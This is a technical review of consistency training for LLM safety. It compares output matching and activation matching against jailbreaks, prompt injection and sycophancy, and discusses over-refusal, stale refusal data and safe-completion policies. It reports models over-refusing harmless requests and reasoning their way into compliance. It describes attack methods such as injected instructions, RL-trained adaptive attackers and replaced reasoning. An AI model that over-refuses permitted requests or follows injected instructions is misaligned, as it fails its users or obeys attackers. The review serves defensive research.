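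*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the responses in safety datasets into the statement of refusal and the reasons for it. Models trained on boilerplate statements refused more harmless requests, apparently because they learned to react to superficial cues. Training on the reasons alone reduced these wrong refusals and rarely made the models less safe. This is only loosely connected to Gemini, whose standard-sounding refusals after output matching went along with more over-refusal, because activation matching trains on no text and its explanatory style is a result of the training, not part of the training data. For output matching, a developer could test whether refusal statements contribute to over-refusal by cutting the opening statement from each self-generated refusal and keeping the explanation.

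Irpan and colleagues also trained Gemini with both methods at once, using the best settings they had found for each method separately. The table averages the two safety benchmarks and the two helpfulness benchmarks.

| Training | Attack success | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Output matching | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

The combined model was almost indistinguishable from the one trained with output matching alone. The researchers suspect that the activation loss had too small a weight to matter. This is quite likely, because AdamW cancels the activation loss's weight of 0.0001 when that loss is used alone, but not when training adds a second loss with a weight of 1. The run therefore provides little evidence about whether a better-balanced mixture could keep the safety of output matching and the helpfulness of activation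 matching.

### What makes an answer stale?

Irpan and colleagues describe their evidence on capability staleness as mixed, because the sycophancy results supported it strongly and the jailbreak results did not. They offer two possible reasons for the difference. The previous generation may not have been outdated enough to do harm, since Gemini 2.0 Flash is much closer to 2.5 Flash than GPT-3.5 Turbo is. The main jailbreak results also measure refusals rather than capability, and the MMLU check did favour fresh answers.

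A third reason may be that a refusal contains little that a stronger model would do better. A stronger model can learn something false from a wrong answer to a physics question, but two competent refusals of the same request differ mainly in wording. If capability staleness came only from errors and weak reasoning, it should hardly appear in refusal data, however old the model that wrote the refusals.

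Irpan and colleagues leave open what drives staleness, including how much of it is a matter of style. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, offer a way to think about the stylistic part. Let $p_0$ be the original model, and let $\alpha$ be the probability that its response to a prompt is acceptable, which here means a refusal. Write $p_0^{+}$ for the model's own responses after a filter has removed the unacceptable ones. For any other source $r$ of acceptable responses, they prove that

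$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p_0)=-\log\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p_0^{+})$$

The first term is the unavoidable distance that comes from always refusing. The second is the extra distance that comes from using another model's refusals, and it is zero only if they have the same distribution as the model's own. For the model that refuses a bare request 70% of the time, the first term is $-\ln 0.7\approx 0.36$ nats. If an older model always begins its refusals with a sentence that the new model would use in only 1% of its own, the second term is at least $\ln 100\approx 4.6$ nats, about thirteen times as much, even if the old refusals are perfectly good.

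The formula does not include the source's ability, so Lee and colleagues argue that a teacher of the same size as the student can still be a poor match. They report that students lost reasoning ability when trained on data from similarly sized models. This is relevant to the experiment Irpan and colleagues propose, in which two equally able models would train on each other's answers. But Lee and colleagues also warn that this distance does not determine how well the trained model performs.

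Their results support the warning. They told Qwen3 models that a prompt was harmful, had them write refusals, and trained them on these refusals mixed with their own answers to harmless prompts. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests went from 64.9% to 64.4%. Training on SafeChain, a dataset with the same prompts but answers from a stronger outside model, lowered it to 60.9%. The share of harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 52.7% to 28.7% with the model's own answers, but only to 47.3% with SafeChain's. Yet training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 carefully selected examples from a larger model, left reasoning accuracy at 65.0%. It reduced harmful responses to 37.4%, but the model then refused 10.8% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 2.0% after training on the self-generated data. Training on outside answers can evidently leave a model's reasoning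 intact, at least when the examples are few and well chosen.

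## Why fixed answers go out of date: forgetting studies and a changed refusal policy

Research on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities while learning something new, suggests why training on outside answers makes a model less capable only in some cases.

### How far the answers move the model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and choosing the right software tool for a request. They trained some versions by supervised fine-tuning on outside answers and others by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. They ran dozens of settings for each method so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well, then tested old skills on six unrelated benchmarks.

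The model's scores on old tasks hardly changed when it learned the new task through reinforcement learning, but they consistently fell when it learned from outside answers. In mathematics, even a small gain from outside answers came with a sharp drop on other tasks.

Reinforcement learning and ordinary fine-tuning use answers from different sources, but reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely. To separate these factors, the researchers tested two more methods on the chemistry task. The first repeatedly sampled answers from the current model and trained only on the correct ones, and it preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning. The second used good and bad answers from outside the model and caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning, so the difference in forgetting came from the source of the answers.

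Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal propose that forgetting depends on how much training changes the model's responses on the new task, measured by the KL divergence from the original model. They tested this on a small network that sorted images of handwritten digits into even and odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so the network could answer correctly in many ways. A curve based on the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method or labels they used. For the language models, it accounted for 71%.

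Suppose such a network, shown a 4, answers "4" 50% of the time, "8" 30% of the time and an odd digit 20% of the time. If a developer keeps only its correct answers, the targets are "4" 62.5% of the time and "8" 37.5% of the time, which is $-\ln 0.8\approx 0.22$ nats from the network's original answers. A dataset that labels every even digit "8" is equally correct but is $\ln(1/0.3)\approx 1.20$ nats away. A model's own filtered answers are always the closest fully correct set by this measure, as Lee and colleagues prove for refusals. This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, but it predicted forgetting nearly as well in the digit experiment, at 93%.

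The researchers then calculated which fully correct fixed labels were closest to the original network's outputs. Training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A stored answer can therefore be harmless if it is close to what the model would have produced. On this account, an old model's answers go out of date when newer models answer differently, even if the old answers are correct.

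Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal do not know why a larger divergence disrupts old skills, and they have not tested the relationship on frontier models. Changes in the digit network's activations accounted for only about half of the variation in forgetting, so a small change in activations is weak evidence that a model has kept its abilities.

### Correct answers with the reasoning missing

A real experiment used training data much like the imaginary physics dataset, which had correct answers but thin reasoning. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) took Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model that reasons at length before it answers, and fine-tuned it on medical answers that contained no reasoning. The model's accuracy on medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273.

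A second run used the same answers indirectly. A copy of the model was given each question together with the stored answer and an instruction to respond in its own way, including its thinking. The model in training was given only the question and was trained to match the copy's predictions. Accuracy rose to 43.7%, and responses stayed fairly long, at 4,180 tokens. The medical content was the same in both runs, so the damage in the first came from copying the form of the answers.

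This makes style a more plausible cause of Gemini's losses on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, though those answers also contained many errors, and the Olmo experiment does not show how much the errors mattered. The technique also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On chemistry questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion.

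In an earlier method with a similar name, from *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024), the model rewrote each target once in its own words before training. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the rewritten answers then become a fixed dataset.

### Old, new and self-generated answers against prompt injection

Research on prompt injection is a closer match to consistency training. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document or web page that the model reads for a user. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with DPO to ignore such instructions. The preferred response answers the user's request as if the document contained no injection, and the dispreferred response carries out the attacker's instruction. When the model itself writes the preferred response, that response is a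 self-generated target from a clean prompt.

The researchers compared three sources for these responses: the model itself, OpenAI's GPT-5, and OpenAI's 2022 model text-davinci-003, whose answers came with the public dataset. The table gives percentages. Higher is better in the first five rows, and lower is better in the last two.

| Test | Before training | Own answers | text-davinci-003 | GPT-5 |
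|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.3 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 85.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 50.0 | 48.0 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| AlpacaEval2 (following instructions) | 44.2 | 44.7 | 40.6 | 45.5 |
| AgentDojo (using software tools) | 59.8 | 84.5 | 15.5 | 57.7 |
| WASP (using websites) | 62.2 | 59.5 | 48.6 | 59.5 |
| Attack success on SEP | 99.7 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 36.2 |
| Attack success on InjecAgent | 53.8 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 28.5 |

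Training on the old answers did serious damage that did not show in the model's MMLU score. The score was the same as after training on the model's own answers, but the model completed only 15.5% of the AgentDojo tasks. Irpan and colleagues relied on MMLU, so they could have missed this kind of capability staleness in the Gemma models.

The size of the benefit from self-generated answers is less certain. The rise on AgentDojo from 59.8% to 84.5% occurred only with this Llama model. Before training, the model often failed to issue a usable command or repeated the same commands, and Chen and colleagues do not know why training fixed this. The WASP percentages are all multiples of 1/37, so the 11-point gap between old and self-generated answers is probably a difference of four tasks.

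GPT-5 is far more capable than the Llama model, but training on its answers left the Llama model much easier to attack. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the two models' styles. That cannot be the whole explanation, because text-davinci-003's style also differed from Llama's, yet its answers protected the model about as well as self-generated ones. The GPT-5 result shows that developers cannot count on fixing stale data by having the strongest available model rewrite the answers.

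### OpenAI's change from refusals to safe completions

OpenAI's refusal policy is a documented example of guidelines changing. Under the old policy on illicit behaviour, the model refused outright if the user's prompt asked for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the policy that replaced it, which OpenAI used in training GPT-5. The new test is whether the response would make harm materially easier. For example, a model may now give a broad overview of the best-known car theft methods, but not detailed guidance. The model must still refuse if the user states an intention to do harm.

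Yuan and colleagues think the old policy suited early models such as GPT-4 but underuses newer models, which can handle finer distinctions. Specification staleness and capability staleness may therefore often occur together, because developers can rewrite the rules once their models improve.

The new training also changed how OpenAI scores responses. In the reinforcement learning stage, each response receives a score for safety, $s$, and one for helpfulness, $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

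$$r=h\cdot s$$

A response can score high on helpfulness by answering the request or by explaining a refusal and offering a useful alternative. Suppose a user asks about car theft. A one-line refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, a general overview 1 and 0.7, and detailed instructions 0 and 1. The three responses would get rewards of 0.1, 0.7 and 0. Under the old policy, the one-line refusal would have been the right answer.

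### What the stored answers would teach

Suppose a developer with a similar policy has a file that pairs jailbreak prompts with short refusals and technical questions with full answers. After the policy changes, the developer trains the new model on this file.

| Request | Stored answer | Response under the new policy | What the stored answer teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common methods of car thieves | One-line refusal | General overview | To refuse a permitted request |
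| Help with a crime the user plans to commit | One-line refusal | Polite refusal with reasons and alternatives | The right decision in outdated words |
| An innocent-looking question whose full answer is dangerous | Full answer | General guidance without the dangerous details | To reveal too much |

For the first request, the new model may already give a good overview when the user asks directly. Training on the stored pair makes the model more likely to reply "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" when the question is wrapped in a role-play, and it may start refusing the direct question too. The developer would probably notice the over-refusal but might blame jailbreak training in general, when the cause is a stored refusal that is no longer correct.

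Stored refusals lose less of their value when a new policy changes how the model refuses but not which requests it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, makes refusals more explanatory but keeps the boundary between refusing and answering. If a developer changed policy only in this way, refusing would still be the right decision in each stored example.

The third kind is the most dangerous because the old answers are too permissive. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a question about equipment for igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3, trained under the old approach, gave full technical details, but it refused when a slightly different wording made the same request sound malicious. Given the first wording, GPT-5 withheld the details and referred the user to safety standards and licensed professionals. A developer who replaced all the old refusals but kept the old helpful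 answers would still be training the model against the new policy.

### What regenerated answers would teach

With output matching, the developer discards the stored answers and keeps the prompts. The updated model answers the plain question about car thieves with an overview. That overview becomes the training target for the role-play version, so the model learns to give the same answer to both. It is no longer trained to refuse a question that the current policy allows. Irpan and colleagues argue for this benefit from the design of their method but did not measure it.

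Yuan and colleagues tested how much such a change can matter by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. The versions had the same architecture, data and amount of safety training, except that the old one was trained to refuse and the new one to give safe completions. On malicious prompts, safe-completion training raised the helpfulness of safe responses by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4, where a bare refusal scores 1. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new version's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%.

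If stored refusals undid the new training completely, a developer might lose a benefit of about this size. But neither model was trained on old data after learning the new policy, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit would disappear. To test this directly, researchers could take a model that already follows the new policy, train one copy on the old refusals and another on regenerated answers, and score both under the new rules.

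### The order of the steps

Regenerated targets follow the new policy only if the model already does so when it writes them. A developer who sampled them before teaching the new policy would collect answers that follow the old one. The work has to happen in this order:

1. Train the model on the new policy and check its responses to clean prompts.
2. Sample new responses to the stored clean prompts.
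3. Discard or correct responses that violate the new policy.
4. Pair the remaining responses with wrapped prompts and train on them.
5. Test the model again on both kinds of prompt.

The third step also requires a new filter. Under the new policy, the jailbreak filter that Irpan and colleagues used would discard every pair whose target is a safe overview and keep only refusals. The selection would then still follow the old policy, even though the targets were fresh. The new filter has to detect dangerous help in a response, which is harder than detecting a refusal.

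The developer should also recheck some of the pairs. If a wrapper adds that the user plans to commit the crime, the new policy calls for a different response than it does for the bare question, so the developer should not train the model to treat the two alike. In the fireworks example, a developer who used the innocent-sounding version as the clean prompt would have trained o3 to give the dangerous details in response to both versions.

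OpenAI's procedure, like *SpecAlign*'s, produces suitable targets before the model has learned the rules. Yuan and colleagues put the new policy in the prompt, recorded the model's reasoning and answers, and had a judge remove unsafe answers. They then trained the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without the policy in the prompt.

This shortcut can lead a model to refer to material that isn't in its prompt. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that their models sometimes opened with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when the prompt didn't contain a text, because the copy that supplied the targets had been given one. They suppressed these phrases by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss, which they describe as a makeshift solution. A safety target could similarly mention a policy document that the user has never seen.

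### How quickly self-generated answers age

Self-generated targets can become outdated enough during training to do harm. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), fine-tuning on answers sampled once from the original model still led to severe forgetting. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data can reduce this forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for programming. Training on a single batch of the original model's successful answers taught the new task less well and caused more forgetting than sampling answers throughout training.

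These findings do not contradict the zero average gradient derived for output matching. That result applies only to the first update on unfiltered samples, and the programming experiment filtered its samples by keeping only successful answers.

This kind of ageing is probably less of a problem in consistency training, because it mostly trains a model to do under a cue what it already does without one. In their jailbreak experiment, Irpan and colleagues made one pass over at most 1,330 pairs in batches of four or eight, so the model received no more than about 330 updates. The risk is greater when a developer trains for longer or saves the answers for the next model.

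Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues estimate that sampling new answers throughout training took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. A single round of sampling before training takes much less computation, and a developer can repeat it after a policy change or at a few points during a long run.

More frequent updates can also do harm. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a model on mathematics using a copy of itself, with extra feedback in its prompt, as the teacher. They varied how the teacher changed during training and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks:

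| Teacher | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 67.4% |
| Frozen throughout | 71.9% |
| Replaced by the current model every ten steps, frozen in between | 72.9% |
| Moved 5% of the way towards the current model at every step | 65.3% |

In this run, the model scored one point lower with a frozen teacher than with one replaced at intervals, and updating the teacher at every step left the model worse than before training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues think that a constantly updated teacher picks up random errors from the model and teaches them back. The best schedule varied with the task. When they trained on tool use, the frozen teacher did better than any teacher updated at every step. Methods that continuously update their targets therefore need some way to keep those targets stable.

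### Fixed answers as an anchor

Fresh answers reflect what the model does now, which may differ from what the developer wants. Suppose the policy calls for an overview when users ask a certain kind of question, but unrelated training has left the model giving one only 80% of the time. Without a filter, output matching trains the model towards the same 80% rate on the wrapped prompt. The next round starts from the resulting model, and nothing in the method restores the rate to 100%.

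A filter can correct the drift as long as the model still produces some acceptable answers. If it produces none, the filter leaves nothing to train on. An approved answer from a fixed dataset still works then, because it does not depend on the model's current behaviour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own method likewise cannot improve performance on tasks where the original model already fails. The problem is most serious for a model whose answers to clean prompts are already misaligned.

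Errors can also build up over successive rounds. Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. With the teacher that moved 5% at every step, the model's performance collapsed after the third subject and stayed near zero. Even with the frozen teacher, accuracy on tool use fell from 48.9% before any training to 9.9% by the end. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers taught mathematics and science more slowly, but the model finished above its starting level in every category.

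Replay, a long-standing defence against forgetting, mixes stored data from earlier training into new training. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that replay may be impossible because the past data are unavailable. A developer that has kept its safety data can use replay, but must first check each answer against the current policy. A set of these answers too small for training can still serve as a test, because it can reveal that regenerated answers have drifted even when they all agree with one another.

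The developer can also keep the decision in a stored answer but replace its wording. The current model would see the question with an approved answer, write its own version, and train on that version without seeing the approved one. This would keep the targets near the model's usual style, and it is close to what Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues did with the medical answers. They found the approach poorly suited to large changes in how a model responds, such as teaching a model to reason aloud when it previously did not. It may therefore work better for maintaining a policy the model mostly follows than for introducing a very different one.

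## Reasoning models under adaptive attack

Irpan and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off and attacked their models only with fixed prompts. Shah and colleagues later trained five open reasoning models with output matching and activation matching, using the same prompt pairs for both. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Shah and colleagues tested each model against fixed attacks and against attackers trained to defeat it.

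### What long reasoning changes

Output matching trains a reasoning model on the reasoning in each target as well as the answer, and Shah and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning per target. If a target has 950 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token refusal, only 5% of the terms in the loss come from the refusal. The model also learns to refuse after a particular kind of reasoning, so an attacker who changes the reasoning may change the decision. Earlier research found that some reasoning models identified a request as harmful, then gradually reasoned their way to complying.

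Activation matching applies its loss only to the six or so template tokens before the reasoning starts, so the amount of supervision stays the same however long the model reasons.

To protect ordinary behaviour, Shah and colleagues added a loss on harmless prompts to both methods:

$$L_{\mathrm{total}}=L_{\mathrm{harmful}}+\lambda L_{\mathrm{benign}}$$

The second term pairs each harmless prompt with itself. Its weight λ was 1 in nearly every run with activation matching. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca and were equal in number to the attack pairs. They are ordinary requests, so they give the model little practice at telling a harmful request from one that only looks harmful.

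### Prompt injection as a consistency problem

For prompt injection, the clean prompt contains the user's task and the material the model reads for it, such as an email. The wrapped prompt is the same but with the attacker's hidden instruction inserted. The model should give the same response to both.

Prompt injection suits consistency training better than jailbreaks do in one respect. A model can fit jailbreak data by refusing everything, but the target for an injection is the answer to the user's task, which differs from one example to the next.

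Shah and colleagues trained the models on 500 injection pairs and tested them on three benchmarks of fixed attacks. For the adaptive test, they used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to attack each version of each target model, rewarding it mainly for successful attacks. Each cell gives the attack success rate in percent before training, after activation matching and after output matching.

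| Model | Open-Prompt-Injection | AlpacaFarm | SEP | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.0 / 0.7 / 0.6 | 50.7 / 0.2 / 1.0 | 61.6 / 2.3 / 4.8 | 100 / 63.0 / 80.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.4 / 0.7 / 0.4 | 64.8 / 0.7 / 2.5 | 73.9 / 2.7 / 4.0 | 96.3 / 59.3 / 94.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 56.7 / 16.5 / 13.6 | 90.6 / 34.2 / 17.8 | 96.5 / 31.7 / 45.2 | 90.9 / 49.5 / 42.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 41.3 / 29.6 / 4.4 | 80.3 / 39.3 / 27.6 | 73.2 / 21.7 / 14.7 | 100 / 37.0 / 57.4 |
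| Gemma-4-E4B | 24.4 / 0.0 / 0.1 | 76.9 / 2.0 / 3.1 | 73.6 / 3.5 / 7.1 | 100 / 96.3 / 98.1 |

A developer who relied on the fixed benchmarks would have greatly overestimated Qwen3-8B's robustness. After output matching, the model resisted at least 96% of the fixed attacks on every benchmark, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on 94.4% of the test examples.

Part of this jump comes from the scoring, which in the adaptive test counted an example as broken if any of eight attempts worked. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the attacker would break a share $1-(1-p)^8$ of the examples. A rate of 94.4% then corresponds to about 30% per attempt, which is still about twelve times the model's rate on the same benchmark's fixed attacks. The attacker's only aim was to make the response begin with a particular harmless word, so the test provides little evidence about injections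 with more complicated goals.

### GPT-OSS-20B and two exceptions

On GPT-OSS-20B, output matching defended better against fixed attacks, but activation matching defended better against adaptive ones. Fixed attacks on Open-Prompt-Injection succeeded 4.4% of the time with output matching and 29.6% with activation matching. For adaptive attacks, the rates were 57.4% and 37.0%, respectively. The adaptive test used AlpacaFarm examples, but output matching had also done better against fixed attacks on AlpacaFarm, so the choice of benchmark does not explain the change in ranking.

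However, the adaptive result probably overstates how robust activation matching is. The 39.3% for fixed attacks on AlpacaFarm is an average over four attack types, so at least one type must have succeeded at least that often. The trained attacker broke only 37.0% of its test examples, despite having eight tries at each. A more capable attacker would have found an attack at least as good as the best fixed one. Because each defended model faced its own attacker, a poorly trained attacker can make a defence look strong.

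Activation matching also left GPT-OSS-20B less useful than output matching did. Shah and colleagues found that the model resisted the injection and completed the user's task in at least one of the eight attempts on 68.5% of examples after output matching, but on only 39.8% after activation matching, the same as before training. Accuracy on Open-Prompt-Injection tasks without an attack fell from 88.8% to 72.1% with activation matching and to 86.0% with output matching. On the other four models, activation matching scored higher than output matching on the first measure, though only by about a point on Gemma-4-E4B.

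Phi-4-reasoning was the only model on which output matching withstood adaptive injection better, though the gap of about 7 points is within the margins of error. Output matching also reduced the model's accuracy on tasks without an attack from 69.6% to 6.7%, and its MMLU accuracy from 75.9% to 58.1%. Shah and colleagues found that settings that preserved the model's usefulness weakened its defence against adaptive attacks.

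The self-generated targets may have caused this damage. Shah and colleagues created them with greedy decoding, but avoided it when they tested Phi-4-reasoning because it often made the model loop without finishing its reasoning. If some targets contained such loops, output matching would have taught the model to repeat them, and the scoring counts unfinished reasoning as a wrong answer. Phi-4-reasoning kept most of its accuracy after activation matching, which uses no written targets. Checking the stored targets for unfinished reasoning would test this explanation.

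Neither method protected Gemma-4-E4B from adaptive injection. The attack success rates are 96.3% and 98.1% in one of the paper's tables, and 100% for both methods in another. The researchers think other training settings might have worked better, though perhaps by making the model less useful.

Shah and colleagues also tried preference optimisation on Qwen3-8B, using the model's own responses as Chen and colleagues did. It lowered attack success only from 63.6% to 56.5% on AlpacaFarm's fixed attacks and from 72.0% to 49.9% on SEP. The method had protected a Llama model well, and it may have done little here because the loss covered the entire reasoning and answer. Shah and colleagues warn that the comparison is not entirely fair, since the method was not designed for reasoning models. The training also left out the harmless examples.

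### Jailbreaks and general knowledge

For jailbreaks, Shah and colleagues trained each model on about 100 pairs, each a harmful request and a rewritten version of it. The adaptive attacker could use the model's earlier responses to refine its attempts. A request counted as broken if any of 40 attempts succeeded. The cells again give percentages before training, after activation matching and after output matching. Higher percentages are better only for MMLU.

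| Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 / 2.4 / 51.0 | 100 / 14 / 36 | 60.9 / 57.4 / 58.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 / 0.0 / 18.4 | 100 / 0 / 30 | 80.3 / 75.0 / 79.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 / 1.0 / 0.0 | 97 / 0 / 15.3 | 75.9 / 70.1 / 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 / 4.5 / 0.0 | 94 / 1 / 1 | 83.1 / 75.2 / 80.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 / 11.2 / 14.3 | 88 / 33 / 57 | 69.6 / 66.9 / 69.2 |

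Under adaptive attack, activation matching did better than output matching on four models and tied with it on GPT-OSS-20B. No attack succeeded against it on Qwen3-8B or Phi-4-reasoning within 40 attempts. The paper says fixed attacks also had uniformly lower success rates against activation matching, but output matching reached 0% on GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning, so activation matching could at best tie on those two models.

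Activation matching reduced general knowledge more than output matching did on every model. MMLU accuracy fell by an average of 5.0 points, compared with 1.7 for output matching, and GPT-OSS-20B lost nearly 8. MMLU does not measure whether the models now refuse harmless requests that look harmful, and Shah and colleagues report no test of this for the jailbreak-trained models. Some of the models' resistance to jailbreaks could therefore come from over-refusal, which had accompanied output matching's safety gains on Gemini.

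### Frozen targets as another possible weakness

Output matching may do worse under adaptive attack because its targets are frozen, and not because it trains on words. Han and colleagues tested a version that keeps the words but replaces the stored targets. At each step, the current model $p_\theta$ responds to the wrapped prompt $w$, and a frozen copy of the original model, $p_0$, which receives the clean prompt $c$, scores every token of that response. Summed over a response, the expected loss is

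$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid w)}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid w)}{p_0(y\mid c)}\right]$$

This loss is the KL divergence used in output matching, with the two distributions swapped. Both losses are lowest when the model responds to the wrapped prompt as the original model did to the clean one. But output matching trains only on the stored responses, whereas this method trains on what the model currently writes. If the model begins to comply with a jailbreak, the frozen copy gives that response a low probability, and training makes it less likely.

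Han and colleagues also trained an attacker against each defended model. On Qwen3-4B, it succeeded on about 12% of the held-out requests after output matching and 0% after the newer method. On Qwen3-8B, the rates were about 4% and 1%. The paper's figures for output matching are inconsistent, since the abstract gives an average defence rate of 87% but the results section gives an average attack success rate of 5%. On GPT-OSS-20B, the two methods were about equally robust, but output matching caused much more over-refusal.

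Frozen targets can explain only part of the weakness that Shah and colleagues found. They and Han and colleagues both trained Qwen3-8B with output matching on about 100 pairs, yet adaptive attacks succeeded on 30% of requests in Shah and colleagues' paper and about 4% in Han and colleagues'. The difference must come from the training settings or the attackers, and it is far larger than the gap between frozen and fresh targets in Han and colleagues' results for that model.

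### Refusal with someone else's reasoning

If output matching ties a refusal to the reasoning before it, changing that reasoning should undo the defence. Shah and colleagues tested this with jailbreaks that had worked on the undefended models. They replaced each defended model's reasoning with the compliant reasoning its undefended version had produced, then let the defended model write the answer. All five models still refused at least 98% of the time after activation matching, whereas most of them often complied after output matching.

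After activation matching, Qwen3-8B wrote another 342 tokens on average when it was free to continue the compliant reasoning, and it still refused in 95% of cases. The scoring identified refusals by their opening words, which is less reliable than reading the full responses.

The order of the tokens may explain this. Activation matching trains the activations at the template tokens, which come before the reasoning. Replacing the reasoning therefore leaves those activations unchanged, and the model can still use them when it answers. In principle, matching them guarantees only the first token of the response, but in this test the effect lasted through a long stretch of contrary text.

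Activation matching may not resist every attack that inserts text into a model's response. In a blog post about their experiments, Gautam and colleagues, a separate team, report that output matching worked well against forced response openings, while methods that train internal states did not.

### A direction that raises and lowers refusal

The second test looked for a simple change in the activations that could account for the defence. For each layer $l$, Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations at the template tokens of the training jailbreaks, then scaled the result to length 1:

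$$d_l=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[h^{\mathrm{ACT}}_{l}-h^{\mathrm{base}}_{l}\right]}{\left\|\mathbb{E}\left[h^{\mathrm{ACT}}_{l}-h^{\mathrm{base}}_{l}\right]\right\|}$$

They then added a multiple of this vector to the original model's activations at later layers, or subtracted it from the trained model's. If the defence works through this vector, adding it should make the original model refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it should make the trained model comply. The table gives refusal rates for Qwen3-8B.

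| Strength | Original model with vector added, jailbreaks | Trained model with vector subtracted, jailbreaks | Original model with vector added, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 94.9% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 61.2% | 58.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 1.2% | 20.7% |

At a strength of 10, each model behaved almost as the other had, but the original model also refused about a fifth of harmless prompts. At a strength of 5, the original model refused most jailbreaks and no harmless prompts. Much of what activation matching taught Qwen3-8B therefore seems to lie along one direction per layer.

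The evidence from the other models is weaker. Qwen3-1.7B showed the same exchange, but it wrongly refused 56.1% of harmless prompts. On Gemma-4-E4B, adding the vector raised refusals of jailbreaks from 7% to only 34%, and subtracting it did not weaken the defence. Phi-4-reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B also showed partial results, and some of their responses were empty or incoherent. Shah and colleagues suspect that each model needs its own choice of layers and strength. They did not extract a matching vector after output matching, so a single direction may not be unique to activation matching.

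Researchers disagree about whether one direction is enough to control refusal (*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, 2026). In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that refusal in another reasoning model depended on both its activations and its written reasoning.

### Why the ranking changed

In the 2025 jailbreak experiment by Irpan and colleagues, output matching cut attack success on Gemini far more than activation matching did. Shah and colleagues found nearly the opposite, and at least four differences between the studies could explain why.

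Long reasoning is the most obvious candidate explanation, and the test with replaced reasoning gives it some support. But Shah and colleagues did not train a non-reasoning model on the same data, so they cannot separate the effect of long reasoning from that of the rest of the set-up.

The amount of training is almost as plausible an explanation. Irpan and colleagues had roughly ten times as many jailbreak pairs per model as Shah and colleagues. After output matching on 100 pairs, 51.0% of fixed attacks succeeded against Qwen3-1.7B, so the method had failed on that model before any attacker adapted. Activation matching may need fewer examples because it always corrects the same few tokens. It also had the advantage of runs that could make up to 70 passes through the data, while most output-matching runs made four to six. In addition, Shah and colleagues tuned its adapter settings for each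 model but used a single recipe for output matching.

The loss on harmless prompts may also have affected the results. The 2025 experiment had no such loss, so over-refusal may have blocked some of its jailbreaks. Discouraging over-refusal would make the model more useful but could remove some of the apparent safety. A run without the harmless prompts would show how much this loss affected resistance to jailbreaks.

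Activation matching already did better against fixed jailbreaks on three of the five models, and adaptive attacks widened its lead on some models. The form of the attacks may matter more than whether they are adaptive. Shah and colleagues' rewritten requests always end just before the template tokens, so the activation loss acts at the same point in every example, while Irpan and colleagues mixed several kinds of wrapper.

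Gupta and colleagues found that how well activation matching reduces sycophancy depends heavily on where the user's suggestion appears. They trained two models without long reasoning, always placing the suggestion before the question. When they moved the suggestion to the end of the prompt, activation matching removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence. Only a few closing tokens then followed the suggestion, much as in Shah and colleagues' data, but the models had not been trained on prompts arranged this way. Activation matching may therefore do well against rewritten requests because its training and test prompts place the attack in the same position.

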